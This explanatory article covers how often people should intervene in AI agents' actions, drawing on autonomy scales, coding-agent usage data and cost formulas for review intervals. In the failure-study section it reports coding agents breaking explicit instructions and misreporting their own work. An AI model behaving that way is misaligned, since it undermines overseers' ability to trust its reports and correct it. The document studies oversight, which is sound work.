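# How often people should intervene in the actions of autonomous AI agents

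## What counts as an intervention and how its frequency is measured

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. It may edit files, run programs, send messages or spend money, and one request from a user can set off hundreds of these actions. The overseer is the person entitled to approve, stop or change what the agent does. This is often the user who set the task, but in a company it may be someone else. An intervention is anything the overseer does that changes or stops the agent's work, such as refusing an action, interrupting the agent or taking over the task.

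How often an overseer should intervene depends on a trade-off between correction and predictability. Every extra check gives the overseer another chance to catch a mistake before later steps build on it. But if a person may overrule an agent at any step, neither the agent nor anyone who depends on its work can count on it finishing what it starts. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant that manages a calendar, which is of little use if it keeps asking for confirmation but may cancel an important meeting if it acts too freely. Frequent intervention can still be predictable, though. If an overseer insists on approving every payment but never intervenes elsewhere, the agent can plan for those interventions more easily than for two a year made on a whim.

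### Where a person can act

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice for shipping, and to fix it. The agent reads the code and drafts a plan. The developer can edit the plan or send it back. Corrections at this stage take little work because the agent has not changed anything yet.

Next the agent needs to run a command. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Such a pause is an approval request. The developer can allow the command, refuse it, or set a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, list the forms these checkpoints take in coding agents, including permission modes, lists of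 allowed and forbidden actions, and tests that a change must pass before it is accepted. The software around the agent enforces some of these checkpoints. Others depend only on a written instruction telling the agent to ask, so another instruction can remove them.

Halfway through, the agent starts to rewrite the payment module, which has nothing to do with shipping. No approval request appears, because the developer has allowed all file edits, but the developer is watching and interrupts the agent by pressing stop. The developer might now explain the mistake and let the agent carry on, or might take over, correct the faulty line by hand and give back only the testing. In review afterwards, the developer reads the finished changes and keeps or reverts them. Code is easy to revert at this stage, but if the agent has also emailed four thousand customers, the review is too late to prevent it.

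An approval is not an intervention, because it takes the overseer's attention but doesn't change what the agent was going to do. A question from the agent, such as which of two shipping rules to apply, is not an intervention either. A study that counts these questions as interruptions will overstate how often the overseer intervenes.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines intervention more narrowly, counting only temporary changes after which the automated system resumes. For example, the driver of a self-parking car can pause it until a group of small children has passed. To protect the ground around a tree, the driver can briefly take the wheel or tell the car to change direction earlier just this once. In a system that makes separate decisions, such as a warehouse program that orders stock, a person can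 intervene by rejecting an order or changing its quantity. Herrmann classes a lasting change to the rules as reconfiguration rather than intervention, and argues that if people have to intervene routinely, they should reconfigure or replace the system, which makes frequent intervention itself a fault to fix.

Policy documents distinguish between a "human in the loop" and a "human on the loop". *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, takes its definitions from the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI: a person in the loop takes an active part in the process, while a person on the loop only monitors it. (The guidelines have a third model, "human in command", for high-level supervision that includes deciding when to use the system at all.) For an agent, the practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. If a developer in the loop goes to lunch, the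 agent waits at its first approval request, but with a developer on the loop it keeps working and may finish the job or get it wrong. Strictly, being in the loop means being able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. According to Herrmann, the guidelines express doubt that this is always possible or desirable.

### Levels of automation and autonomy

Engineers were grading the division of labour between people and machines long before language models. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited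 time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the human. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether. Level 5 roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop, and level 6 to having a human on the loop.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another. For example, an agent that searches a thousand documents unasked, but sends no letter without permission, is highly automated in acquiring information and much less automated in acting.

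In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) doubt that the scale's levels form an ordered ranking. A computer that only supplies options may hold more power than one that picks among them, if it filters the options and the human has no other way to learn what they are. They also recall that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", a limit that later users of the scale forgot. This limit matters a good deal for agents because their jobs involve many steps. A coding agent takes hundreds, and it may operate at level 10 when it reads a file, level 6 when it edits one and level 5 when it publishes the result. No single level describes the whole job, and the overseer's workload depends on how many steps fall at each level.

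For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, which they name after the role left to the user:

1. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the work, can edit the agent's plan directly and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant advises while the agent leads. This user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no means of taking control.
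4. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle that it cannot resolve, or a consequential action that needs consent.
5. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from capability. A designer can require a very able agent to ask before each step, or let a program that only does arithmetic run all day without supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The level names can be misleading, because "consultant" has a different meaning in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with Feng's. In the earlier scale, the consultant is the AI, which contributes only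 when a human calls on it. In Feng's, the consultant is the human, and the agent is in charge of the work.

A level of this kind specifies what a person can do, but not how often they do it. An approver may get two requests a day or two a minute, depending on which actions need consent. Feng and colleagues suggest one way to measure involvement, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user helps, at first only by approving and rejecting, and then more in each new round until the agent passes. The result is the least involvement the agent needs to reach that success rate. Measuring how much involvement people choose in everyday use is a separate task that requires counting their interventions.

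### Five counts and their denominators

In a hypothetical one-hour session, the coding agent takes 200 actions over ten turns. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the point when the agent stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. Standing rules allow 150 of the actions, and the other 50 lead to approval requests. The developer refuses two of these requests and also interrupts the agent twice.

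| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions reviewed | 50 requests ÷ 200 actions | 25% |
| Override rate | 2 refusals ÷ 50 reviewed actions | 4% |
| Interruptions per turn | 2 interruptions ÷ 10 turns | 20% |
| Interventions per session | 2 refusals + 2 interruptions | 4 |
| Time between interventions | 60 minutes ÷ 4 interventions | 15 minutes |

The same developer, in the same hour, therefore intervenes at a rate of 4% or 20%, depending on what is counted. Suppose that 40 of the 50 requests were for test runs, which the developer never refused, and that the developer writes a standing rule to allow them. The next session is identical except that the developer clicks "approve" 40 fewer times. The share of actions reviewed falls from 25% to 5%, which looks like less oversight. The override rate, the share of requests refused, rises from 4% to 20%, which looks like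 a worse agent or a stricter developer. Refusals as a share of all actions stay at 1%.

The other counts have flaws too, because they can change even when the overseer is as strict as before. If a new version of the agent splits each edit into two smaller ones, every rate per action drops. If a faster model does the same work in half the time, the time between interventions halves. Longer tasks raise the number of interventions per session.

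Whether experienced users appear to oversee an agent more or less than newer users can depend on whether approvals or interruptions are counted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let all actions run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

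The denominator of an intervention rate often depends on the available data. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can't reliably link separate requests into sessions for agents that other companies build on its models. For those agents, it counts individual tool calls (single uses of a tool by the agent). A sample of tool calls gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row. The numerator is also uncertain, because a model judged from the context whether a person was involved, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement in these tool calls as upper bounds.

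### Why an override rate says little by itself

Of the five measures, the override rate seems most like a score of the agent's performance. But a low rate may mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer is lazy, and simple algebra shows why the override rate alone can't be used to distinguish these cases.

Let p be the agent's error rate, meaning the share of reviewed actions that are wrong or dangerous. Let d be the catch rate, the share of those wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and let f be the wrong-override rate, the share of sound actions that the reviewer refuses or changes. Out of N reviewed actions, p·N are wrong, and the reviewer stops p·d·N of them. The remaining (1 − p)·N are sound, and the reviewer overrides (1 − p)·f·N of those by mistake. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

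override rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

An override rate alone measures neither the agent's performance nor the reviewer's, because it depends on three unknowns: the agent's error rate (p), the share of errors the reviewer stops (d), and the share of sound actions the reviewer stops (f). For example, an override rate of 3%, or 30 overrides in 1,000 reviewed actions, could come from a good agent with a careful reviewer (p = 2%, d = 100%, f about 1%). The agent makes 20 errors, and the reviewer stops all of them along with about 10 sound actions. The same rate could come from a poor agent with an inattentive reviewer (p = 20%, d = 15%, f = 0). In that case the agent makes 200 errors, and the reviewer stops 30 and lets 170 through. A reviewer who refuses 3% of actions at random, without reading any of them, also produces a 3% override rate, whatever the agent does.

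Measuring the share of overrides that were justified does not help, because the inattentive reviewer scores higher (all of them) than the careful one (two in three).

Trends in the intervention rate are no more reliable than a single rate as a measure of the agent's performance. If the rate in the second case falls from 3% to 1.5%, the agent's error rate may have halved, from 20% to 10%. Or the agent's error rate may be unchanged while the share of errors the reviewer catches has fallen from 15% to 7.5%, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough.

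With a very good agent, the override rate depends mostly on the second term of the formula, the sound actions that the reviewer refuses. If only one action in a thousand is wrong, and the reviewer catches every error but also refuses 1% of sound actions, there will be about eleven overrides per thousand actions, and ten of them will be mistakes. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, warns of the same effect in alarms. When the event is rare, even a very sensitive warning system can give mostly false alarms. Improving the agent further would barely change the override rate, because almost all overrides are already the reviewer's mistakes.

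To tell the cases apart, someone has to recheck actions the reviewer approved. A random sample of 50 would probably contain about nine errors in the second case, where 170 of the 970 approved actions (about 17.5%) are wrong, and none in the first. Rechecking a sample of the overrides as well makes it possible to estimate p, d and f. The method needs a judge who can recognise wrong actions better than the original reviewer could, and for some actions nobody can do that until they see the consequences.

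## How often people intervene in deployed agents

Most published data on how often people intervene comes from coding agents, and the largest datasets come from Anthropic, which can observe its own product in use. Evidence for other kinds of work comes mainly from surveys and small case studies. The reported rates have different denominators, from single approval requests to whole projects, so they can't be compared directly.

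### New and experienced users

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, experienced Claude Code users both auto-approved and interrupted roughly twice as often as newcomers. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The auto-approval figures compare users with fewer than 50 sessions to those who had reached 750, while the interruption figures start from users with around ten sessions.

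Rates of auto-approval and interruption can rise together because refusing a request and interrupting the agent are two ways of preventing the same bad action. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one when the request appears, and that refusal doesn't count as an interruption. Auto-approval removes the requests, so the user has to interrupt the agent to stop it midway. A user who switches to auto-approval and stays just as strict will therefore refuse less and interrupt more.

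This switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose the rate at which people interrupt depends only on whether a session is auto-approved, not on their experience. Anthropic found interruptions in 5% of turns when a fifth of sessions were auto-approved, and in 9% when two fifths were. To match those figures, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others, assuming that sessions have equal numbers of turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have better instincts for when to step in, or may bring harder tasks that need more input.

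Turn length could matter too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. The study used a model to judge users' skill at the task, which is different from experience with the tool. But if experienced users resemble experts in this respect, and newcomers resemble novices, 100 turns by experienced users would contain about 1,200 actions and 9 interruptions, while 100 turns by newcomers would contain about 500 actions and 5 interruptions. Experienced users would then interrupt slightly less per action.

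The comparison also has a selection problem. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, so the comparison mixes the effects of learning with differences between users who stayed and users who left.

Anthropic found that its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is encouraging, because inattention alone shouldn't improve results. But people who build a product are not typical users of it, and it is unclear how much of the change came from better models and how much from staff learning to give better instructions.

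### Who stops the agent, and why

Anthropic also used its model to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common reasons were:

| Why people interrupt Claude | Share | Why Claude stops by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
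| They have enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They want to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Several of the reasons on the left are unrelated to mistakes. Users would sometimes interrupt even an agent that never made any, because they had changed their minds or wanted to do the next part themselves.

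Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that the difference grew as tasks got harder. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, found the opposite. It collected almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who opted to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 4.5%. The results may differ partly because the studies define clarification differently. The Stanford study's example of a clarification is a call to a special question tool, whereas a model reading whole sessions could also detect questions that the agent wrote as ordinary text.

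The two sources roughly agree about interruptions, but interruptions are a small part of how users respond to agents. Baumann and colleagues found that in about 46% of turns, users pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. If these replies count as interventions, the rate rises from 4.5% to just over 50%. The 46% is a rough figure because a model labelled the turns, and in a test on 100 prompts it agreed with people about what was pushback only 79% of the time. The label also covers users who changed their own minds. The dataset misses most cases of the most drastic intervention, throwing away everything the agent produced, because developers usually don't publish those logs.

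These rates stayed fairly level from January to September 2026, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% during roughly the same period. The Stanford data therefore don't show the decline that Anthropic saw among its staff.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer's reply showed that the agent had gone wrong. The sessions include 5,785 from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not fully independent. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%; some episodes fell into more than one group. One of the broken instructions was a request to stop asking for confirmation. About 90% of the episodes took extra effort from the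 developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage.

The logs showed a resolution in only 9% of the episodes, and 91% of those resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user. Tang and colleagues counted only failures that a developer had complained about, so the sample excluded errors that the agent noticed and fixed by itself. The high share of user corrections is therefore largely a result of the method, and is not strong evidence that agents can't repair their own mistakes.

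### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic does not give the sample size or the period for these figures, and it published them in an announcement that argues for handing most approvals to an automated reviewer.

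People seem to read plans and approve everything else without reading it. This may be because a developer is likely to have a view on whether to rebuild the checkout page, but much less likely to have one on which command searches the files. Anthropic's study of expertise found that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The Stanford logs also fit this interpretation, since the tool call that marks the end of planning makes up 0.1% of all calls but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

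However, the gap doesn't prove that people are careless about single actions. Users may simply find more to object to in a plan, which has many more places to be wrong. Suppose a user objects to 3% of single actions, and suppose a plan bundles 16 of them. If the objections are independent, the chance that the plan contains at least one objectionable action is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

A user who was equally strict about both would therefore produce exactly the gap that Anthropic reports. Real plans vary in length and the exact match is a coincidence, but the example shows how much of the difference could come from the amount a user reviews at once. Users who ask for a plan first may also be more inclined to dispute it, and rejecting a plan may only be a request for a small change. Tests that plant an action known to be dangerous give better evidence of inattention. In Anthropic's experiment with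 1,053 paid testers, most approved the dangerous action.

Many users have turned off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

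The 97% therefore covers only the requests that remain after all this. Rules of this kind should mostly remove actions that users would have approved anyway, which should lower the approval rate. But the rate seems to have risen from 93%, an earlier Anthropic figure cited by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Better agents, less attentive users or a different sample could explain the rise.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to offer a similar choice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a default mode that needs frequent human approval and a "Full Access" mode that avoids these interruptions by removing oversight. In April 2026 OpenAI added an automated reviewer, and sessions that use it stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. That August, Anthropic made an automated reviewer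 the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Approval rates measured before these changes come from a way of working that many users have since left.

It is hard to tell whether people make up for this by checking the finished work. Amplifying, a tracker of coding-agent activity, estimates that 87.5% of about 1.29 million pull requests from Codex (proposed changes to a shared code base) were merged between late June and mid-August 2026. Only 2.9% of those had a review on record at GitHub, the site that hosts the code. But a developer who works alone can read every line without leaving a record, so the figure is a better measure of formal review than of how closely people check the code.

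### Oversight that the counts miss

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. They found four kinds of oversight work:

- **A priori control** takes place before the task begins. A developer might write standing instructions for the agent, or list things that it must never delete.
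- **Co-planning** means drafting a plan together with the agent and breaking the task into pieces small enough to test.
- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent work and stepping in when needed.
- **Post hoc review** means checking and correcting the result.

Counts of interruptions and refusals leave out most of the oversight that people exercise through instructions. A developer who spends an hour writing careful instructions and then never has to step in would appear in the logs to have exercised no oversight.

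The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and when they did, they mostly glanced at the activity log. This seems at odds with Anthropic's view that experienced users move from approving actions to actively watching. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect there was little to watch because their participants gave agents such small tasks, and 17 interviews from the summer of 2025 are too few to overturn a pattern in a far larger dataset. But interruptions in 9% of turns only show that someone was watching during those turns, so we don't know what users were doing during the other 91%.

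Interruptions also differ in how much work they involve. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In a log, this looks the same as an interruption to give a quick hint.

The developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They skimmed, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan. That assumption makes it less reassuring that users reject 39% of plans, because reading a plan carefully protects people only if the agent then follows it. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common complaint was that the agent had not followed instructions. How much the developers checked also depended on what the code was for. One who had to answer for code in a larger system said, "I read every single line", while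 another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

### Beyond coding

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025), the broadest survey, questioned people who build agents between July and October 2025. It analysed 86 systems in production or on trial, across 26 fields including finance and healthcare. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. With 60 answers, sampling error alone is about twelve percentage points either way, and people in the researchers' professional networks are probably overrepresented.

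These numbers reflect how companies design their agents more than how overseers behave. Of 20 teams interviewed separately, 16 had fixed their agent's sequence of steps in advance. One agent, for example, helps clinicians get insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. The survey seems to count any point where a person has to act as an intervention, even if that person changes nothing, so the numbers are closer to the share of actions people review than the share they override.

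*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of 49 requests for new software features at the researchers' own company, Zafin, a financial technology company that serves banks. People using the company's own agent platform had to steer, correct or guide the work 2.9 times per request on average, with a median of 2. The averages for the two products involved were close, at 3.0 and 2.6, but the second product needed more rounds of work per request (9.4 against 6.7), so its agents needed noticeably less help per round. Although the company serves banks, the work studied was programming.

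Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents is broader, but about half of those calls were also for software. At most 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. None of these figures measures how often the person changed anything.

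Anthropic warns against applying the Claude Code results too widely. Software is unusually easy to supervise because a developer can run it, compare versions and review it before release, so it is reasonable to let an agent work and correct it afterwards. In other fields, checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it, and errors can go unnoticed for longer. The team behind the insurance agent learns of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Overseers in such fields might keep approving each step for longer than programmers do, or they might stop checking sooner. Data from programmers can't show which is more likely.

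The product's settings shape the figures as well. Claude Code used to ask before most actions by default, so new users started out approving things whether or not they wanted to. An agent that acted without asking from the first day wouldn't show the same shift from approving to interrupting. Users of other agents seem likely to look for ways around frequent requests too, since Claude Code users have done so through rules, settings and bypass modes. There is much less reason to expect the same rates of intervention, and an interruption rate of 5% or 9% is a poor benchmark for an agent that sends payments or books operations.

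## Calculating when a check is worth its cost

Usage data show how often people check agents, but not whether the checks are worth the time. That depends on how often the agent errs, how much harm an error does, how long a check takes and how good the reviewer is. The simplest calculations assume that the reviewer's quality stays the same however many checks there are. This assumption is unrealistic and favors frequent checking, because it ignores fatigue.

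### A single action

Suppose an agent proposes an action, and a person can review it before it runs. As before, p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the catch rate and f is the wrong-override rate. Let L be the loss the reviewer avoids by stopping a wrong action, H the harm of stopping a sound one, and c the cost of the review itself. On average, a review avoids a loss of p·d·L. It costs c, plus (1 − p)·f·H for the sound actions that the reviewer stops by mistake. So a review pays if

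p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·H

Suppose the online shop's agent wants to change a shipping rule. One such change in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong one costs the shop £1,000. A review takes £1 of the developer's time. The developer also refuses 2% of sound changes, and each refusal costs £50 in delay and rework. A review therefore costs £1.99 on average, about half of which comes from wrong refusals. If the developer catches half of the wrong changes, a review avoids £5.00 in losses on average and is clearly worthwhile. But in an experiment described in the next section, reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions. At that rate a review avoids only £1.36, so the shop would do better to skip it.

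With these numbers, the break-even catch rate is about 20%. Even if reviews took no time, wrong overrides would still cost £0.99 per change, so a reviewer who caught fewer than one in ten wrong changes would do more harm than good. Review is also worth less when the agent makes fewer errors. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, reviewing these changes costs more than it saves once fewer than about one in 250 is wrong.

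A second reviewer is worth less than the first because fewer errors are left to find. If the second also catches half of what remains, the review avoids £2.50 in losses and costs a little under £2, so it is still worth doing. A third would avoid only £1.25, which is less than it would cost. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the value of a second check depends on how often it misses the errors that the first one missed. Two people who read the same misleading summary will probably miss the same errors.

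The inequality leaves out what the overseer learns from a review. Someone who never looks at the agent's work can't know that p is 1%, so it makes sense to review a small random sample even where the calculation doesn't justify it. The inequality also overstates the benefit of review when a wrong action is stopped but its replacement is wrong too, because the full loss L isn't avoided.

### The interval between checks

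In a long task, the overseer may prefer to look in every so often rather than review each action. Suppose a check takes time C, the agent makes a serious error once in every M of working time on average, and all its work after an error is useless until the overseer catches it. If the overseer checks at intervals of T, the checks take up a share C/T of the time. An error happens on average halfway between two checks, so it wastes T/2 of work. Errors arrive once every M, so the share of time wasted is T/(2M). The total cost per unit of time is

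C/T + T/(2M)

A shorter interval reduces the waste but increases the time spent checking. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

T = √(2CM)

If a check takes 3 minutes and errors occur every 10 hours (600 minutes), the best interval between checks is √(2 × 3 × 600), or 60 minutes. Checking then takes up 5% of the time, and wasted work takes up another 5%.

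This formula was developed for long computations on large machines, which save a copy of their state, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy all their work. J. W. Young worked out the best interval in 1974, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler derivation. A crash is obvious immediately and destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, whereas an agent's error can go unnoticed and spoil the work done from then until the next check. The average loss is half an interval in both cases, and according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), that average holds for any distribution of crashes. Repair time hardly affects the best interval, because it adds the same amount per error whatever the interval.

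The best interval between checks grows with the square root of the agent's reliability. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, erring once every 40 hours instead of once every 10, the best interval only doubles, from 60 to 120 minutes.

Missing the best interval by a fair amount raises the total cost only slightly. In the original example, checking every 30 minutes or every two hours would raise it from 10% to 12.5%. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that M is hard to estimate, even for computers, but an overseer whose estimate is wrong by a factor of four will choose an interval that is wrong by a factor of two, which adds only those 2.5 percentage points.

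Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested a version of the rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. A program checked the work at regular intervals, and when it found an error, the model redid everything since the last check. When each check counted as one step of work, the formula predicted that checking every four steps would minimize the total work, at 24.4 steps. The measured total was 24.2. The formula predicted 33.6 for checking after every step and 38.0 for checking only at the end. When the researchers counted each check as four steps, the best of the intervals they tried doubled to eight steps. These results are good evidence for the arithmetic, but they don't show how well the rule works with human reviewers, because the checker never made a mistake and the researchers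 chose how much work each check counted as.

If an overseer can see that something has gone wrong but can't tell where, all the work since the last check has to be redone. Each error then wastes a whole interval of work instead of half, and the best interval is about √(CM), or 42 minutes in the example.

### What belongs in the cost of a check

The formula uses a fixed C, but reading two hours of an agent's work takes longer than reading one. If reading time is proportional to the amount of work, the overseer spends the same share of the day reading whatever the interval, so reading time doesn't affect which interval is best. Only the fixed part of C does, such as the time spent putting other work aside and remembering what the agent was doing. If that part is one minute, the best interval falls from 60 minutes to about 35. With no fixed time, checking after every step would be best, as Zhao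 and colleagues also found for their version of the rule.

The main reason to leave long gaps between checks is therefore to reduce how often people switch tasks. Long gaps make sense for someone who has to leave a meeting for each check, but someone already watching the agent has little reason to wait an hour before looking closely. The fixed cost of a check also includes any disruption to the agent's work.

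Wrong overrides also lengthen the best interval between checks. If one check in 50 leads the overseer to throw away half an hour of sound work, that adds an average of 0.6 minutes per check, and the best interval in the original example rises from 60 to 66 minutes.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Now suppose that each check catches an existing error only with probability d. It takes 1/d checks on average to catch it. The first check comes T/2 after the error, and each further check comes T later, so the error survives for an average of

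T/2 + (1/d − 1)·T = T·(1/d − 1/2)

Putting this in place of T/2 gives a total cost of C/T + T·(1/d − 1/2)/M, and the best interval becomes

T = √(CM / (1/d − 1/2))

For a perfect reviewer, d is 1 and the formula reduces to Young's. With checks of 3 minutes, the results are:

| Time between errors | Catch rate | Best interval | Time lost to checks and wasted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100% | 60 minutes | 10% |
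| 40 hours | 100% | 120 minutes | 5% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 35 minutes | 17% |
| 10 hours | 13.6% | 16 minutes | 37% |

The last figure is rough, because the formula is accurate only when the losses are small. In a long task, a poor reviewer should check almost four times as often as a perfect one, even though the single-action calculation showed that the same poor reviewer should not check at all. A single action gives the reviewer only one chance to catch an error, but in a long task an uncaught error continues to spoil the work, and the next check offers another chance to find it.

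This advice depends above all on the assumption that the catch rate d stays the same when checks become more frequent. If halving the interval also halves the catch rate, T/d doesn't change, so errors survive at least as long as before, while the overseer spends twice as much time on checks. More frequent checking reduces the waste only if the catch rate falls proportionally less than the interval, and fatigue could easily make it fall by at least as much.

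The formula also assumes that every check is a fresh chance to find the error. A reviewer who missed an error because they misunderstood the task will probably miss it again, however often they check. Other errors can't be seen at first. A wrong tax code, for example, may look fine until the end of the month. For computers, *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula still holds if such delays are short compared with the time between errors. Saxena and colleagues find that when the delay is very long, the best interval is at least as long as the delay. A copy saved before the error is detected may already contain it.

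### When agents make their errors

Young's formula assumes a constant error rate, but agents' errors may not be spread evenly. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and trace each failure back to the error that started it. In the larger of their two collections, this first error typically came 18% of the way through the run. A constant error rate could produce the same pattern, but only if an average run contained nearly four errors serious enough to make it fail. The annotations include a second independent error in only about a third of runs, so errors probably do cluster early. This suggests checking the plan and the first few steps closely, then leaving longer gaps between checks.

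Errors also seem to make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an older GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain some of this gap by causing both the first failure and the next. But if errors do lead to more errors, an undetected one does more harm than wasting the work that follows it, which is a reason to check sooner.

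The formula also assumes that catching an error is enough to put the agent back on course. But restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have worked in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have gone wrong again. An overseer who finds such an error has to change the instructions.

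In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error that an overseer could have found before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. These were all failed runs in test environments with no people involved, so they can't show how often agents err in normal use or how many of the errors a person would have caught.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Periodic checks limit how much work an error wastes, but even frequent checks come too late to prevent harm that happens all at once, such as emailing the wrong price to all the shop's customers. In the cost formula, this harm is a constant that doesn't depend on T. Irreversible actions therefore need approval beforehand, however often the overseer checks the rest of the work.

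The single-action inequality still determines which of these approvals are worth asking for. If a wrong email costs £20,000 and the other numbers stay the same, a review that catches only 13.6% of errors prevents an expected loss of £27 per email and costs £1.99. The review is worth its cost, but an expected loss of £173 per email remains, so the shop shouldn't treat the approval as proof that the email is safe.

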